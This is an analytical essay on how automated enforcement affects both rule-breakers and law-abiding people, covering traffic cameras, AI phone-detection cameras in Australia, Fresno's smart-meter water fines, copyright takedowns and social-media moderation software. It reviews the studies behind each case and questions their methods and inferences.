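Obeying a speed limit takes some attention. In *Lowering thresholds for speed limit enforcement impairs peripheral object detection*, Bowden, Loft and colleagues (2017) used a driving simulator to test the effect of reducing how far drivers could exceed the limit before risking a fine. With a stricter threshold, drivers were worse at noticing objects at the edge of their vision and found driving more demanding. They were apparently watching the speedometer more and the road less.

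These drivers obeyed the speed limit at the expense of their attention, which the law also requires. Nobody knows whether the loss of attention causes enough crashes to offset the benefit of lower speeds. Bowden said in *Strictly enforcing the speed limit may make drivers worse* (2017) that her team next wanted to add pedestrians, cyclists and braking cars to the simulator to find out whether this inattention leads to accidents.

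Australian police allow some leeway above the limit but don't disclose how much, according to ITS International's *When speed compliance becomes a safety issue*. A driver who assumes there is no leeway may watch the speedometer more closely than the actual threshold requires. Bowden thought more consistency might help.

Houston started its red-light camera program in 2006 and eventually covered 66 intersections. In November 2010, voters narrowly banned the cameras against the wishes of the police and the mayor's office, and the city switched them off at once. The referendum removed all the cameras regardless of how many crashes each intersection had recently had, which gave Gallagher and Fisher a natural experiment. They used 12 years of police crash records to compare the camera intersections with similar ones that had never had a camera.

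Red-light enforcement nearly stopped after the camera program ended. In the following year, police issued 17,282 red-light tickets citywide, barely more than the 17,055 issued at a single intersection in the program's last fiscal year. Angle collisions, in which one car typically hits the side of another crossing its path, rose by 26 percent at the former camera sites. All other collisions fell by 18 percent, or 19 percent in the published version of the study, which the American Economic Association's *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (2020) summarizes.

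These two changes roughly canceled out because angle collisions make up only about a third of all crashes. Of every 100 crashes at a typical intersection with a camera, about 33 would be angle collisions and 67 would be other kinds. Without the camera, there would be about 42 angle collisions and 55 other crashes, or 97 in total. Gallagher and Fisher's own estimate was a 3 percent fall in total crashes, too small to distinguish from no change. They also found no significant change in the number of crashes with injuries.

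The likely reason is that cameras make drivers more likely to brake when the light turns yellow. A driver close to the intersection can brake hard or keep going, and she may not know whether she will get there before the light turns red. Without a camera she would probably keep going, since she would get a ticket only if a police officer saw her. With a camera, a ticket is almost certain if she misjudges the timing, so she brakes, and the driver behind may hit her. Braking may be sensible for her if the expected fine is larger than the expected harm to her from stopping.

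Most earlier studies had found that red-light cameras reduced total accidents at intersections by 10 to 20 percent. Gallagher and Fisher think the choice of intersections inflated those estimates. Their own results come from one city, but were similar when they compared its intersections with ones in Dallas that still had cameras. Gallagher still thinks cameras can be useful at intersections where side-on collisions are common year after year.

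### Drivers who were already obeying

Average speeds can hide how a camera affects lawful drivers. Suppose three cars are doing 70, 60 and 45 km/h where the limit is 50. A camera that only deters speeding might slow them to 50, 50 and 45. One that also chills lawful driving might slow them to 60, 50 and 35. The average is about 48 km/h in both cases. Most speed-camera studies report average speeds or the share of cars over the limit, so we learn much more from them about speeders than about drivers who were already under the limit.

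Corbett and Simon's conformers said cameras made no difference to them, which is some evidence against a chilling effect. But none of the four types describes a driver who already kept to the limit and then slowed down further. Corbett and Simon could have counted such a driver as either a conformer or one of the deterred.

The students in Marciano's study slowed more than they had to near visible cameras on the 90 km/h stretch, driving about 10 km/h below the limit, although most were speeding again soon afterward. This added about a second and a half to their drive over the 300 meters around each camera. Students facing hidden cameras had a median speed about 5 km/h below the same limit, but no group drove the road without cameras, so it is impossible to tell whether fear of the cameras slowed them down. In Curitiba, drivers who were already well below the limit slowed by less than 1 km/h,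 if they slowed at all.

Lawful driving changed more clearly at Houston's intersections. Driving through a yellow light is legal in Texas, so a driver who brakes hard for fear of a ticket gives up something the law allows. The study counted crashes and didn't observe braking, so it is an inference that drivers did this, but it is hard to explain otherwise why other collisions fell after the city removed the cameras. Gallagher and Fisher also found hints that the cameras had diverted a little traffic to other intersections. Some of those drivers may have been habitual red-light runners who committed their violations elsewhere, and others may have been careful people who didn't want to risk a mistake.

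A speed limit gives careful drivers a safe choice that a yellow light doesn't. The police may keep secret how far over the limit they tolerate, but someone doing 30 mph in a 30 zone doesn't need to know. The drivers Corbett and Simon studied most often guessed that cameras in such zones were set to 35 mph, and next most often 40 mph. Some thought that driving up to 10 mph over the limit was legal. For these drivers, the hidden threshold was a reason to go faster. A driver approaching a yellow light has only a moment to judge her distance. AI cameras now detect phones in drivers' hands, and a driver has no dial to show how the software will classify what she is holding.

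## AI phone cameras in Australia and automatic water fines in Fresno

In 2019, Australian police officers issued drivers 97,367 fines for illegal phone use. In 2024 they issued 40,931, but cameras led to another 289,995, according to the National Road Safety Data Hub's *Key insights*. In New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland and South Australia, software picks out possible offenses, but people decide whether to issue a fine.

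### From photograph to fine

Alexander Jannink, whose company Acusensus built the New South Wales cameras, told the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the Increase in Victoria's Road Toll* (2020) how the system selects pictures for human review. The camera photographs every passing car through the windscreen from several angles, one of them steep enough to show a phone held below the steering wheel. Software at the roadside finds the driver in the picture and calculates the likelihood that the driver is touching a phone illegally. If the likelihood is high, the system sends the picture to a human reviewer. Otherwise it deletes the picture, so nobody sees most of them.

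The human review is more elaborate. In Victoria, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a worker at the contractor Jenoptik first checks each flagged picture, and a team leader confirms that the camera was in the right place. Two workers then judge the picture independently. If they disagree, a team leader decides. If the staff can't tell, they send the picture to the police, who also make the final decision on every fine. Reviewers can reject unclear pictures. Jenoptik gave the auditors a picture of a wallet as an example of something people could mistake for a phone.

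Victoria's cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles between July 2023 and September 2025. For every 1,000 vehicles, the software flagged 147, Jenoptik's staff passed 7 on to the police, and the police issued fines for 6. A little over half of the fines were for seatbelt offenses.

Queensland's camera software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and flagged 2.7 million of them, or 1.3 percent, for people to review, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). A contractor's reviewers narrowed these to 137,000. The state revenue office, where two people look at each case, issued 114,000 fines, including some that it later withdrew. About one assessment in 1,800 led to a fine.

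One picture can count as two assessments, because the software can check it once for a phone and once for a seatbelt. If it always did both, it checked about 104 million pictures, and roughly one in 900 led to a fine. The same driver can also appear in many pictures, since a commuter who drives past a camera twice a day, 240 days a year, would pass it 480 times. The intervention rate is therefore a poor guide to anyone's chance of a fine over a year, which must be far higher for a driver who picks up her phone every morning.

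In both states, the contractors' reviewers rejected about 95 percent of what the software flagged. Most of these flags were presumably false positives, though some may have been real offenses that the picture didn't clearly show. The drivers never heard about these flags, so the system may rarely fine innocent people even if most of the software's flags are wrong. The counts aren't enough to tell how often it does, because they record what the reviewers decided and not whether they were right.

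### Warning letters in South Australia

South Australia switched on cameras at five sites in Adelaide in June 2024. For three months the police sent only warning letters. On September 19 they began issuing fines of $556 plus a $102 levy, along with three demerit points, which count toward losing a license.

The Premier of South Australia reported that the cameras at first detected about 1,300 drivers a day. The figure fell to about 350 by the end of the warning period and to below 200 after six months of fines. Most of the fall happened before anyone had to pay. A driver who knew the timetable and cared only about money could have kept texting until September 18. Some drivers may not have known that the fines hadn't started. Others may have learned from a letter that even resting a phone on one's leg is illegal, or wanted to break the habit before it became expensive. Anyone who stopped because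 of the publicity, without getting a letter, showed anticipatory compliance.

Police figures support the later part of the decline. South Australia Police issued 2,544 fines in the first week, or 363 a day, according to its *Wake-up call for phone-wielding drivers* (2024). It issued 28,120 in the first three months, an average of 309 a day, according to its *Mobile phone detection camera three-month expiation update* (2024). The six-month total was 46,476, which works out to about 204 a day in the following three months.

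It is less clear whether drivers stopped using their phones away from the cameras. All five sites had warning signs, and the motoring club RAA had listed the sites in *Distracted motorists beware* before the cameras started operating. A driver could put her phone down for a few hundred meters and then pick it up again, much as others brake for a speed camera. The state also ran a publicity campaign while it was sending the letters. The published figures include no comparison group, so they can't separate the effects of the campaign, the letters and drivers' knowledge of the sites.

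Thompson and Wundersitz (2024), in *Mobile phone detection cameras in South Australia*, recommended adding relocatable cameras to raise the perceived risk of being caught across the wider road network. Drivers presumably worry less about fixed cameras when they are nowhere near one. Some drivers didn't respond even to marked sites. One driver got 41 fines in three months, totaling about $27,000.

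### Falling rates and an unknown safety benefit

New South Wales moves some of its cameras around the state, so drivers can't be sure where they are. Bernard Carlon of Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, gave the Victorian inquiry the first three rates below. The agency's secretary, Josh Murray, gave the last one, as Shepparton News reported.

| Period in New South Wales | Vehicles whose driver was illegally using a phone |
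|---|---|
| Pilot in 2019, no penalties | 1 in 82 |
| Warning letters, December 2019 to February 2020 | 1 in 295 |
| First five months of fines, from March 2020 | 1 in 432 |
| 2025 | 1 in 1,200 |

Here too, the rate fell most steeply before the fines began. That drop is hard to interpret, because most of the pilot's detections came from fixed cameras, and the state may have checked a different mix of roads afterwards. The first fines also coincided with the start of the pandemic, which changed who was driving. But neither problem easily explains the fall of almost two-thirds between 2020 and 2025, which is better evidence of lasting deterrence than the Adelaide figures.

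Some drivers may still be using phones where the cameras can't see them. When a member of the Victorian inquiry suggested that drivers could easily hide a phone from the camera, Carlon replied that his agency had seen little of this and that a $20 cradle was a simpler solution. However, reviewers can't count phones that are hidden from the camera. Drivers were already hiding phones from police officers before these cameras existed. *The effect of cellphone position on driving and gaze behaviour* cites research in which about 80 percent of drivers reported doing so. Drivers who hold a phone low have to look farther from the road, so hiding phones from the cameras could make the remaining phone use more dangerous.

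In Victoria, the share of road users breaking the phone or seatbelt laws fell from 0.69 percent in July to September 2023 to 0.47 percent two years later. In its business case, the government had expected the share to halve about every 12 months, which would have brought it to 0.17 percent. In surveys, 52 percent of people reported using a phone while driving in 2022, 51 percent in 2023 and 52 percent in 2024. Perhaps many drivers used their phones less but didn't quit, or put them away only where they expected a camera.

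The Victorian auditors could not establish whether the program had made the roads safer. Crash data don't reliably show whether a phone or an unworn seatbelt was to blame, and the justice department had not arranged to collect this information before the cameras were introduced. Road deaths rose from 266 in 2022–23 to 295 in 2024–25, but the auditors didn't attribute the rise to the program's failure, since many other things affect road deaths. The first phase of an outside evaluation found that camera fines changed offenders' behavior less than a police officer's fine or a court appearance did. The second phase, due in May 2027, will cover crashes.

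Transport for NSW used a model to estimate that also using the phone cameras to enforce seatbelt rules would prevent about 17 to 26 deaths over five years. The model assumed a deterrent effect of 20 to 30 percent, so its estimate isn't evidence that the cameras deter drivers.

### A phone in its mount

A Queensland factory worker named Anthony was driving through Brisbane with his phone in a windscreen mount, as he had done for years. Queensland law allows drivers to mount a phone, but not to hold it or rest it on their body. He received a $1,161 fine and four demerit points for having the phone on his lap. CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* reported that the two pictures on the notice showed it in the mount. The Queensland Audit Office later described a process under which at least three people should have looked at the case before the notice went out.

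Anthony didn't know he could email the revenue office and ask for a review. He thought he would have to go to court, taking time off work and making somebody cover his shift, or accept the fine and lose what he called "a third of your licence." He did neither, because the revenue office withdrew the fine after CarExpert started asking questions. The mistake caused him some worry and effort but cost him no money. A driver without a journalist's help might have given up and paid.

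Other disputes are about what counts as a phone, or as holding one. South Australian police fined Ben Digance over a photo that shows his fingers together as if around a phone, but no visible phone, according to The Nightly's *Mobile phone detection cameras slammed as drivers in NSW and SA rally*. In Queensland, a court acquitted a driver because his device was not a mobile phone in the ordinary sense, but conceded that "reasonable minds might differ" (QLS Proctor's *Motorist wins court challenge over mobile phone infringement* (2022)). The court also remarked that drivers didn't regularly challenge such fines. A small number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that the fines are accurate.

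Human reviewers don't catch every kind of error, either. CarExpert also reports that Queensland gave double demerit points to almost 2,000 drivers because someone had set up the program incorrectly. The state wrongly suspended 626 licenses as a result. All the drivers had broken the law, but not badly enough to deserve the double penalty.

These stories give lawful drivers a reason to be nervous. They might stop using a mounted phone for directions, or avoid scratching an ear or picking up a wallet near a camera. But there seems to be no published study of whether drivers have given up anything lawful because of the cameras. Anthony doesn't mention taking down his phone mount.

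Such a study would need to count mounted phones, but the programs delete almost all their pictures of lawful driving. Victoria's regulations require that pictures the software rejects be deleted within 24 hours. This protects drivers' privacy, but researchers can't go back through the pictures to see whether lawful habits changed. The software could count mounted phones before deleting the pictures, without storing anything about the drivers.

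### Water meters in place of inspectors

Smart water meters do record lawful behavior. By 2013, Fresno, California, had installed them at all 114,508 of its single-family homes, and each meter sent a reading every 15 minutes. The city allowed lawn watering on only three nights a week in summer and relied on five part-time inspectors, the "water cops," to enforce the limit. In the summer of 2016, 68 percent of households used enough water during banned hours to suggest they had broken the rule at least once. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) puts the inspectors' detection rate at 0.4 percent.

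From July to September 2018, the researchers and the city ran an experiment that randomly assigned households to inspectors or to automatic enforcement. A mailer told each household which one it would get and how large the fines would be. A sprinkler and an indoor leak can look the same on a meter, so the city presumed that anyone who used more than 300 gallons in an hour during banned times was watering outdoors. Households got only a warning for the first month with a violation, a $50 fine for the second and a $100 fine for the third. To test milder rules, the researchers raised the threshold to 500 or 700 gallons for some households and cut the fines to a half or a quarter of the usual amount for some.

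Browne and colleagues analyzed 88,904 households. Automatic enforcement raised the share fined from 0.1 to 14.3 percent. It reduced violations by 17 percent, from 3.7 to 3.1 per household per month, and water use by 2.9 percent. The city assigned the households at random, so publicity can't explain the difference, though it might in Adelaide. Compliance was far from complete even though detection was nearly certain. In an average month, 47 percent of the households under automatic enforcement still exceeded 300 gallons, compared with 51 percent of the others.

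One reason may be that lawn sprinklers run on timers, and resetting them takes effort. The reduction in water use also grew over the summer, from 1.5 percent in July, before any fines, to 4 percent in September. Smaller fines worked about as well as larger ones. Baumann and Friehe's laboratory players had also responded more to the chance of punishment than to its size. The fines in Fresno may have been hard to notice, though, because they arrived on the following month's water bill and the city charged them in only two of the three months.

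### Households that broke no rule

Most of the water saved seems to have come from the nearly 64 percent of households that never committed a violation during the experiment. This could be a chilling effect, in which law-abiding people use less water than they are allowed. It could also reflect deterrence and anticipatory compliance, because the group includes any household that read the mailer, reset its sprinklers and so never broke the rule. Others may have cut back on forbidden watering that was too light for the meter to flag. The comparison between violators and non-violators is also weaker than the rest of the experiment, because households were not randomly assigned to those groups.

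Households under automatic enforcement used less water and didn't appear to shift their watering from banned to permitted hours. In October and November, when the summer restrictions no longer applied, they still used about 292 gallons a month less than the comparison group, so they had also cut some lawful use. Some may simply have left their timers at the lower settings they chose in August, so the drop doesn't necessarily reflect fear. In a drought, a city may also be glad to see people use less water than the rules allow.

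The threat of fines can also change behavior when no one is fined. In *Automated Enforcement of Irrigation Regulations and Social Pressure for Water Conservation* (2021), West, Fairlie and colleagues studied a similar policy that a city announced but never put into effect. The city told households that had exceeded the threshold in one earlier week, about a third of all accounts, what their fines would have been. According to Browne and colleagues' summary, these households then cut their water use by 31 percent. That figure isn't comparable with Fresno's 2.9 percent, which is an average over everyone under automatic enforcement, including people who had never used much water. But it fits Penney's expectation that people respond more strongly to a threat aimed at them personally. It also fits the early fall in Adelaide, where drivers also received letters about what they had done.

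### Why Fresno gave up

Automatic enforcement in Fresno increased complaints far more than it reduced water use. The number of households calling the utility each month rose by 654 percent, and the number calling to complain or dispute a penalty rose by 1,102 percent. The city had to stop penalizing violations for 12 days in August to catch up with the calls. Callers said their meters were faulty or their lawns would suffer, and some objected to the use of their data. Many ended their calls by asking for help with their sprinkler timers.

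Part of the increase came from the larger number of penalties. But even among households that had received a warning, those under automatic enforcement were about 50 percent more likely to call. Wealthier households and heavy water users made a disproportionate share of the extra calls. Some people were also angry about the experiment because their neighbors had been assigned a different threshold or fine. A permanent program with the same rules for everyone might therefore have provoked fewer complaints.

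Residents also called city council members, some of whom raised concerns about "Big Brother." The city suspended fines the day after the experiment ended. In April 2019, the council voted unanimously to allow more hours of watering, raise the threshold to 400 gallons and halve the maximum fine to $100. It also banned fines based on meter readings, which left enforcement to the inspectors again.

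## Users whose posts are removed or hidden by software

Fresno told households in advance how it would enforce its watering rules, but social media users often learn what a platform prohibits only when its software removes one of their posts. Some never learn, because the platform hides the post without telling them.

### Posting less after a copyright notice

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner who finds her work online can send the platform a takedown notice. If the platform removes the material, it tells the user, who can file a counter-notice to get it back. Many large copyright owners use software to find material and send notices, which can lead to takedowns of material that doesn't infringe. The television company Starz once got Twitter to remove more than 20 tweets in a weekend, including a journalist's tweet that linked to a news story. The journalist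 wrote in the journalism magazine CJR that he filed a counter-notice and at first heard nothing back. Starz said a monitoring contractor had gone too far.

In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?* (2023), Matias, Mou and colleagues tested whether people post less after receiving a takedown notice. They found 9,818 Twitter accounts through Lumen, a database of these notices, and collected 5,171,111 tweets from them. Penney, who worked on the study, told Lumen in an interview that the accounts had received their notices in January and February 2020.

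On average, users had been tweeting a little more each day before the notice, and they tweeted a little less each day after it. A review of removal research by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) puts the overall fall in tweeting at 3.2 percent.

In this interrupted time series study, the researchers measured behavior repeatedly before and after a notice and looked for a change at that point. They used the trend before the notice to estimate what would have happened without it. This estimate is unreliable if people tend to receive notices when they are unusually active.

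Suppose a user tweets 15 times a day in busy weeks and 5 times a day in quiet ones, and that busy and quiet weeks are equally common. If every tweet has the same small chance of drawing a notice, three in four notices will arrive in busy weeks. He will average 12.5 tweets a day in weeks when he gets a notice and 10 a day afterward, a drop of a fifth that would happen even if he never read the notice.

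Such bursts would produce a rise like the one before the notices. If the researchers extend that rise past the notice, they predict more tweets than people would have written even without a notice. Their statistical tests make random noise an unlikely explanation for the fall, but they don't rule out a regular pattern of bursts. When Matias and colleagues released preliminary results in 2020, they planned a follow-up with a matched comparison group. If posting fell just as much in similar accounts that had the same burst but got no notice, the notices would not explain the fall.

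If the analysis includes suspended accounts, suspensions could also explain a fall this small, because it would happen if only about three average accounts in every hundred stopped posting. A single news event is a less likely cause, since the notices arrived on different days over two months.

Even if the notices did cause the fall, they could simply have deterred infringement. The researchers had not analyzed what the tweets contained, so the missing ones could have been pirated football clips or lawful parodies.

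### Lawful posts that stay offline

In an earlier study, *Chilling Effects in the Internet Age*, Penney looked at whether the removed material came back. He drew random samples of 500 notices sent to Google's Blogger service and 500 sent to Twitter between January 2012 and July 2013, then visited the accounts.

| What Penney found | Blogger | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Material online | 12% | 3.4% |
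| Material offline, account still open | 43% | 56% |
| Account deleted, moved or locked by the user | 13% | 11% |
| Account suspended by the platform | 32% | 29% |

He also judged whether copyright law might have allowed the posts, mainly under fair use, which permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. Where the account was still open but the material was offline, he thought a defense was likely in 11 percent of the Blogger cases and possible in another 17 percent. For Twitter, the figures were 15 and 23 percent. The likely cases make up about 5 percent of all the blogs and 8 percent of all the Twitter accounts.

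Penney considers this compelling evidence of a substantial chilling effect. But the platforms, not the users, took the material down, and he infers the chill from users' failure to file a counter-notice or post the material again. Some users may have feared a lawsuit, while others may have lost interest in the post or never opened the email. Penney draws on the legal scholar Wendy Seltzer's argument that making people reassert their right to speak works like a tax on speech. This requirement can keep lawful posts offline, but people who don't respond because they can't be bothered to fill in a form aren't giving up speech out of fear.

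Deleting an account is the user's own act, so it is stronger evidence of a change in behavior. Of the Twitter users who had deleted or locked their accounts, 21 percent had a likely fair use defense. But people also leave Twitter for other reasons, and Penney did not have a comparison group of similar users who received no notices, so we can't tell how many would have left anyway.

*Privacy and Legal Automation* (Penney, 2019) combined these findings with a survey of 1,296 people, who imagined that they or a friend had received a notice like those sent under the copyright law. According to a summary by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 75 percent said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online after such a notice, and 72 percent said they would be less likely to share things they had made themselves. Fifty-nine percent said it would inhibit their online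 searching. Only 34 percent said they would challenge a takedown they thought was wrong, and women were less willing to do so than men.

The 75 percent and the 3.2 percent fall on Twitter measure different things, since three-quarters of users could each drop one topic without tweeting much less overall. The gap between the figures is therefore weak evidence that people exaggerate. A better reason to doubt their predictions comes from a 2020 French survey, also in the Stanford review, of people who had had an upload blocked. Of these, 58 percent had challenged the most recent block, and 56 percent of the challenges succeeded. An upload filter is less frightening than a legal notice, which may explain part of the difference, but people still seem to be poor judges of how they would react to a removal.

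### Just above and just below the threshold

Facebook's software gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement. If the score passes one threshold, Facebook hides the comment, and other people can see it only by changing a setting to show all comments. If the score passes a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns the author. A user who has recently broken the rules also cannot post for a day.

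Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used these thresholds to study 412 million comments that US adults posted in the summer of 2022. (Cheng worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.) A comment scoring 0.901 is much like one scoring 0.899, but if the deletion threshold were 0.9, Facebook would normally delete only the first. Which side of the threshold such a comment falls on is mostly luck, so comparing how the two commenters behave afterward is almost like running an experiment. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

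Facebook sometimes deletes a comment that scores below the line after a user reports it, and sometimes leaves up one that scores above it. To account for this, the researchers divided the change in later violations by the change in the chance of deletion. If crossing the line raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduced later violations by 0.05 per user, an actual deletion would reduce them by 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1 per user.

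The design passed the usual checks. Users on either side of the cutoff had behaved alike beforehand, and comments didn't cluster just below it. Facebook's users apparently couldn't stop right at the cutoff, unlike the users in Ahmadi and colleagues' model.

The table gives the estimated effect of a deletion on users who hadn't recently broken the rules, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Each row covers the whole period since the deletion.

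| Period | Change in comments and posts | Change in number later hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) |
| 14 days | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) |
| 21 days | −3.95 (−9.38 to +1.48) | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) |
| 28 days | −1.99 (−10.12 to +6.14) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |

Users just below the threshold made about 13 comments in the first week, and Facebook hid or deleted 0.23 of them on average. Relative to these averages, a deletion reduced commenting by about a third and rule-breaking by about half. The effect on commenting faded while the effect on rule-breaking lasted, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred users from breaking the rules but not from commenting.

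The first week, however, looks less harmless, because the drop in comments is what a short-lived chilling effect would look like. Of the 4.55 comments that users didn't post, Facebook's software would have acted on only about 0.12 and left the other 97 percent alone. Some of those may have broken rules in ways the software would have missed, and some users may have been annoyed rather than afraid.

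The recovery in commenting is also less certain than it sounds. After 28 days, the estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of ten comments to a gain of six, partly because the researchers could follow fewer users for that long. Most of the reduction in rule-breaking also came in the first week, though it didn't reverse afterward.

Deletion also improved the behavior of other people in the conversation. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, it reduced later violations by about 0.95, from a level of about 1.5. The reduction was still 0.88 when the researchers excluded the person who wrote the deleted comment. Fear of a penalty is unlikely to explain this, because Facebook gave the other participants no sign that it had deleted anything. They probably broke fewer rules because the deleted comment was no longer there to respond to. Software can thus reduce rule-breaking without deterring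 anyone, but comparing only the totals before and after would make the reduction look like an effect of the penalty.

Hiding comments had no significant effect on rule-breaking or on commenting. But Facebook hides comments at a lower score than it deletes them, and hiding more serious comments might have had a larger effect. At the deletion threshold, the study compared deleted comments with hidden ones, so the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing may be larger than these figures suggest.

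### Messages from bots and from people

Reddit consists of thousands of communities called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators often use bots. When a moderator or bot removes a post, the user often gets a public comment explaining why. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) gathered 11.8 million of these messages from 2021 to 2025 and looked at what 9.3 million users did next.

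Users who received a message from a bot complied most and censored themselves least. Users censored themselves most after a message from a "modteam" account, which a subreddit's moderators share, and nearly as much after one from a moderator's personal account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot's message feels like a rule being applied impersonally, whereas users can't clearly tell whether a shared account is a person or a machine, so an appeal seems impossible. If they are right, automating enforcement could reduce self-censorship.

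But the researchers measured self-censorship only by how much people posted. Each user got a score between 0 and 1, which rose as their posting fell. It reached 0.5 when they posted about 16 percent as much as before, a steeper drop than 95 percent of Reddit users have in an ordinary month. A user whose posting halved would score about 0.16, and one whose posting didn't change would still score about 0.065. The average difference between bots and modteams was 0.085, which is noticeable on this scale but doesn't mean that an extra 8.5 percent of users censored themselves.

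The score doesn't show why someone stopped posting. It also misses users who keep posting but tone down what they say, which is how Penney expects people to respond to a chilling effect.

The researchers also did not observe compliance separately. They counted a user as compliant if she did not sharply cut her posting and did not have an unusually large share of her later posts removed. Since most users never have another post removed, much of the bots' advantage in compliance just reflects the lower rate of self-censorship among users whose posts were removed by bots.

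Zhou and colleagues identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the username. They treated any account without those words or "modteam" in its name as a person. This method misclassifies human moderators whose usernames happen to contain "bot", such as Talbot, and bots whose usernames contain none of these words. Such errors probably hide a real difference between bots and people more than they create a false one, but the researchers had no independent record of which accounts were bots.

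Moderators also use bots for different cases than the ones they handle themselves. Bots wrote 86 percent of the messages, and over half of these concerned the user's account, for instance because it was new or had too little karma, the points Reddit users earn when others like their contributions. Only 18 percent of modteam messages and 15 percent of those from personal accounts did. Harmful or illegal content accounted for 7 percent of modteam messages but only 0.5 percent of bot messages. A newcomer turned away for lack of karma has a reason to post more elsewhere on Reddit.

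Zhou and colleagues partly answer this objection. The difference between bots and humans persisted within every category of violation and was larger for harmful content than for bad formatting. Still, moderators may leave obvious cases to a bot and deal personally with users who argue. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish cause and effect. They also can't compare explained removals with silent ones, because everyone in their data received a message.

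### Filters that nobody announces

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials of silent filtering by the neighborhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data but didn't pay the researchers.

In the 2022 trial, half of the users no longer saw certain offensive comments by default. The software could filter a comment only after another member reported it, and by then many people had already read it. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12 percent. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, the software scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them and kept the most toxic ones out of the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent.

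In both trials, the filter had no effect on how much people posted, how often they visited or how many offensive things they wrote themselves. The trials had so many users that the researchers could have detected very small effects.

Despite the 95 percent figure, the second filter made only a small change to members' feeds. During the follow-up period, members without it saw an average of roughly 148 posts each, of which 0.085 were offensive, or about one offensive post for every 12 members. Most people would hardly notice the loss of so few posts. The change might be bigger on a platform with more abuse.

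The trials also don't show how people react to enforcement, only how they react to seeing a little less nastiness. Nextdoor randomly assigned the readers of offensive posts, not the writers, and didn't tell the writers that it was filtering anything. Some readers may have realized that the comment filter existed, because they could see a switch for turning it off, but in the first trial they used the switch in under 1 percent of the cases where it appeared. Nobody could learn from the switch that their own comment was hidden from others.

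The results are more relevant to Bao and Liu's model, in which a cleaner feed encourages civil people in the majority to post and can discourage those in the minority. Total posting on Nextdoor didn't change, but Grüning and Katsaros compared members by activity level, not by politics, so opposite reactions could have canceled each other out.

### What a notice seems to add

Grüning and Katsaros think notification explains why Facebook's deletions changed behavior when its hidden comments and Nextdoor's filters did not. Facebook told users that it had deleted their comments. Users who don't know that a platform has hidden their comments can't react to it.

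The notice could plausibly explain why deleting a Facebook comment affects its author differently from hiding it, but nobody has isolated the notice's effect. Deletion also prevents all other users from reading the comment and moves its author closer to a suspension. A cleaner test would hide the same kinds of comments for everyone and inform a random half of their authors. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to notify authors when they remove or demote content, so comparing European users with others might approximate this test.

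If the notice does make the difference, it probably has drawbacks as well as benefits. After a warning, Facebook users broke the rules less, but for a week or two they also posted less permitted content. Silent filtering avoids this loss, but users can't contest a mistake they don't know about. People may also suspect the filtering, and creators who believe a platform is hiding their videos may start to disguise their words.

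### People who never posted

Data on removals would not include a nurse who took down her photograph of a wound before anyone complained, or a colleague who heard her story and never posted a photograph.

Studies that follow users whose posts were removed can miss people who were deterred from posting. Suppose 100 people each want to post something lawful that comes close to breaking a platform's rules. Forty have heard about suspensions and don't post. The other 60 post, and the software wrongly removes three of the posts. Researchers who follow those three users might find them all posting normally again within a month, but would never learn about the 40. The three are also an unusual group, because the general threat of removal had not stopped them from posting.

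Even Facebook's well-matched comparison doesn't solve this problem. Users whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold may be as aware that Facebook deletes content as users whose comments scored just above it. If that awareness makes both groups more careful, both will comment less, and the comparison won't detect the effect. Nextdoor's control group likewise used a platform that already had moderators and rules.

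Some researchers have also studied users whose own posts were not removed. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) studies Reddit users who saw the explanations for other people's removals, though these users were active enough to come across them. Penney's survey included people who had not received a notice, but they were responding to an imaginary one. A platform could better measure the effect on such users by announcing a new filter in some communities before others and counting posts from all members in both groups, including those who had never posted. It could also count the drafts that people write and then abandon.

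## Creators who change their words to avoid suspected suppression

Many people who worry about moderation keep posting but change their words in the hope of getting past moderation software. This is called algospeak. On TikTok, they write "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill", or use a corn emoji to mean "porn".

Some of these users fear removal, but many fear shadowbanning, in which a platform reduces a post's reach without telling its author. The platform might keep the post out of search results or stop recommending it. *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to 2001, when moderators of the forum Something Awful began limiting the reach of people who had joined to harass others. Secrecy made sense there because a harasser who knows his posts are hidden may open a new account. But because of that secrecy, an author can't tell whether a post was restricted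 or just unpopular.

### Guessing at the rules from view counts

Suppose one in five of a creator's videos flops for reasons unrelated to her wording, such as a dull opening. She says "suicide" in one of the flops, suspects the word and switches to "unalive" in her next video. Even if the platform ignores both words, the next video has an 80 percent chance of doing better, so the switch would seem to work for about 80 of every 100 creators who tried it. If they then used "unalive" in every video, they would never find out how those videos would have done with "suicide". The other 20 might decide that the software had learned to detect "unalive" too.

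In *Why do I Censor Myself on Instagram?*, a sex educator says she now misspells "sex" on every platform. When she started posting in 2020, she spelled everything correctly and her views were dismal, but she was also a beginner, and she says her early videos weren't highly edited.

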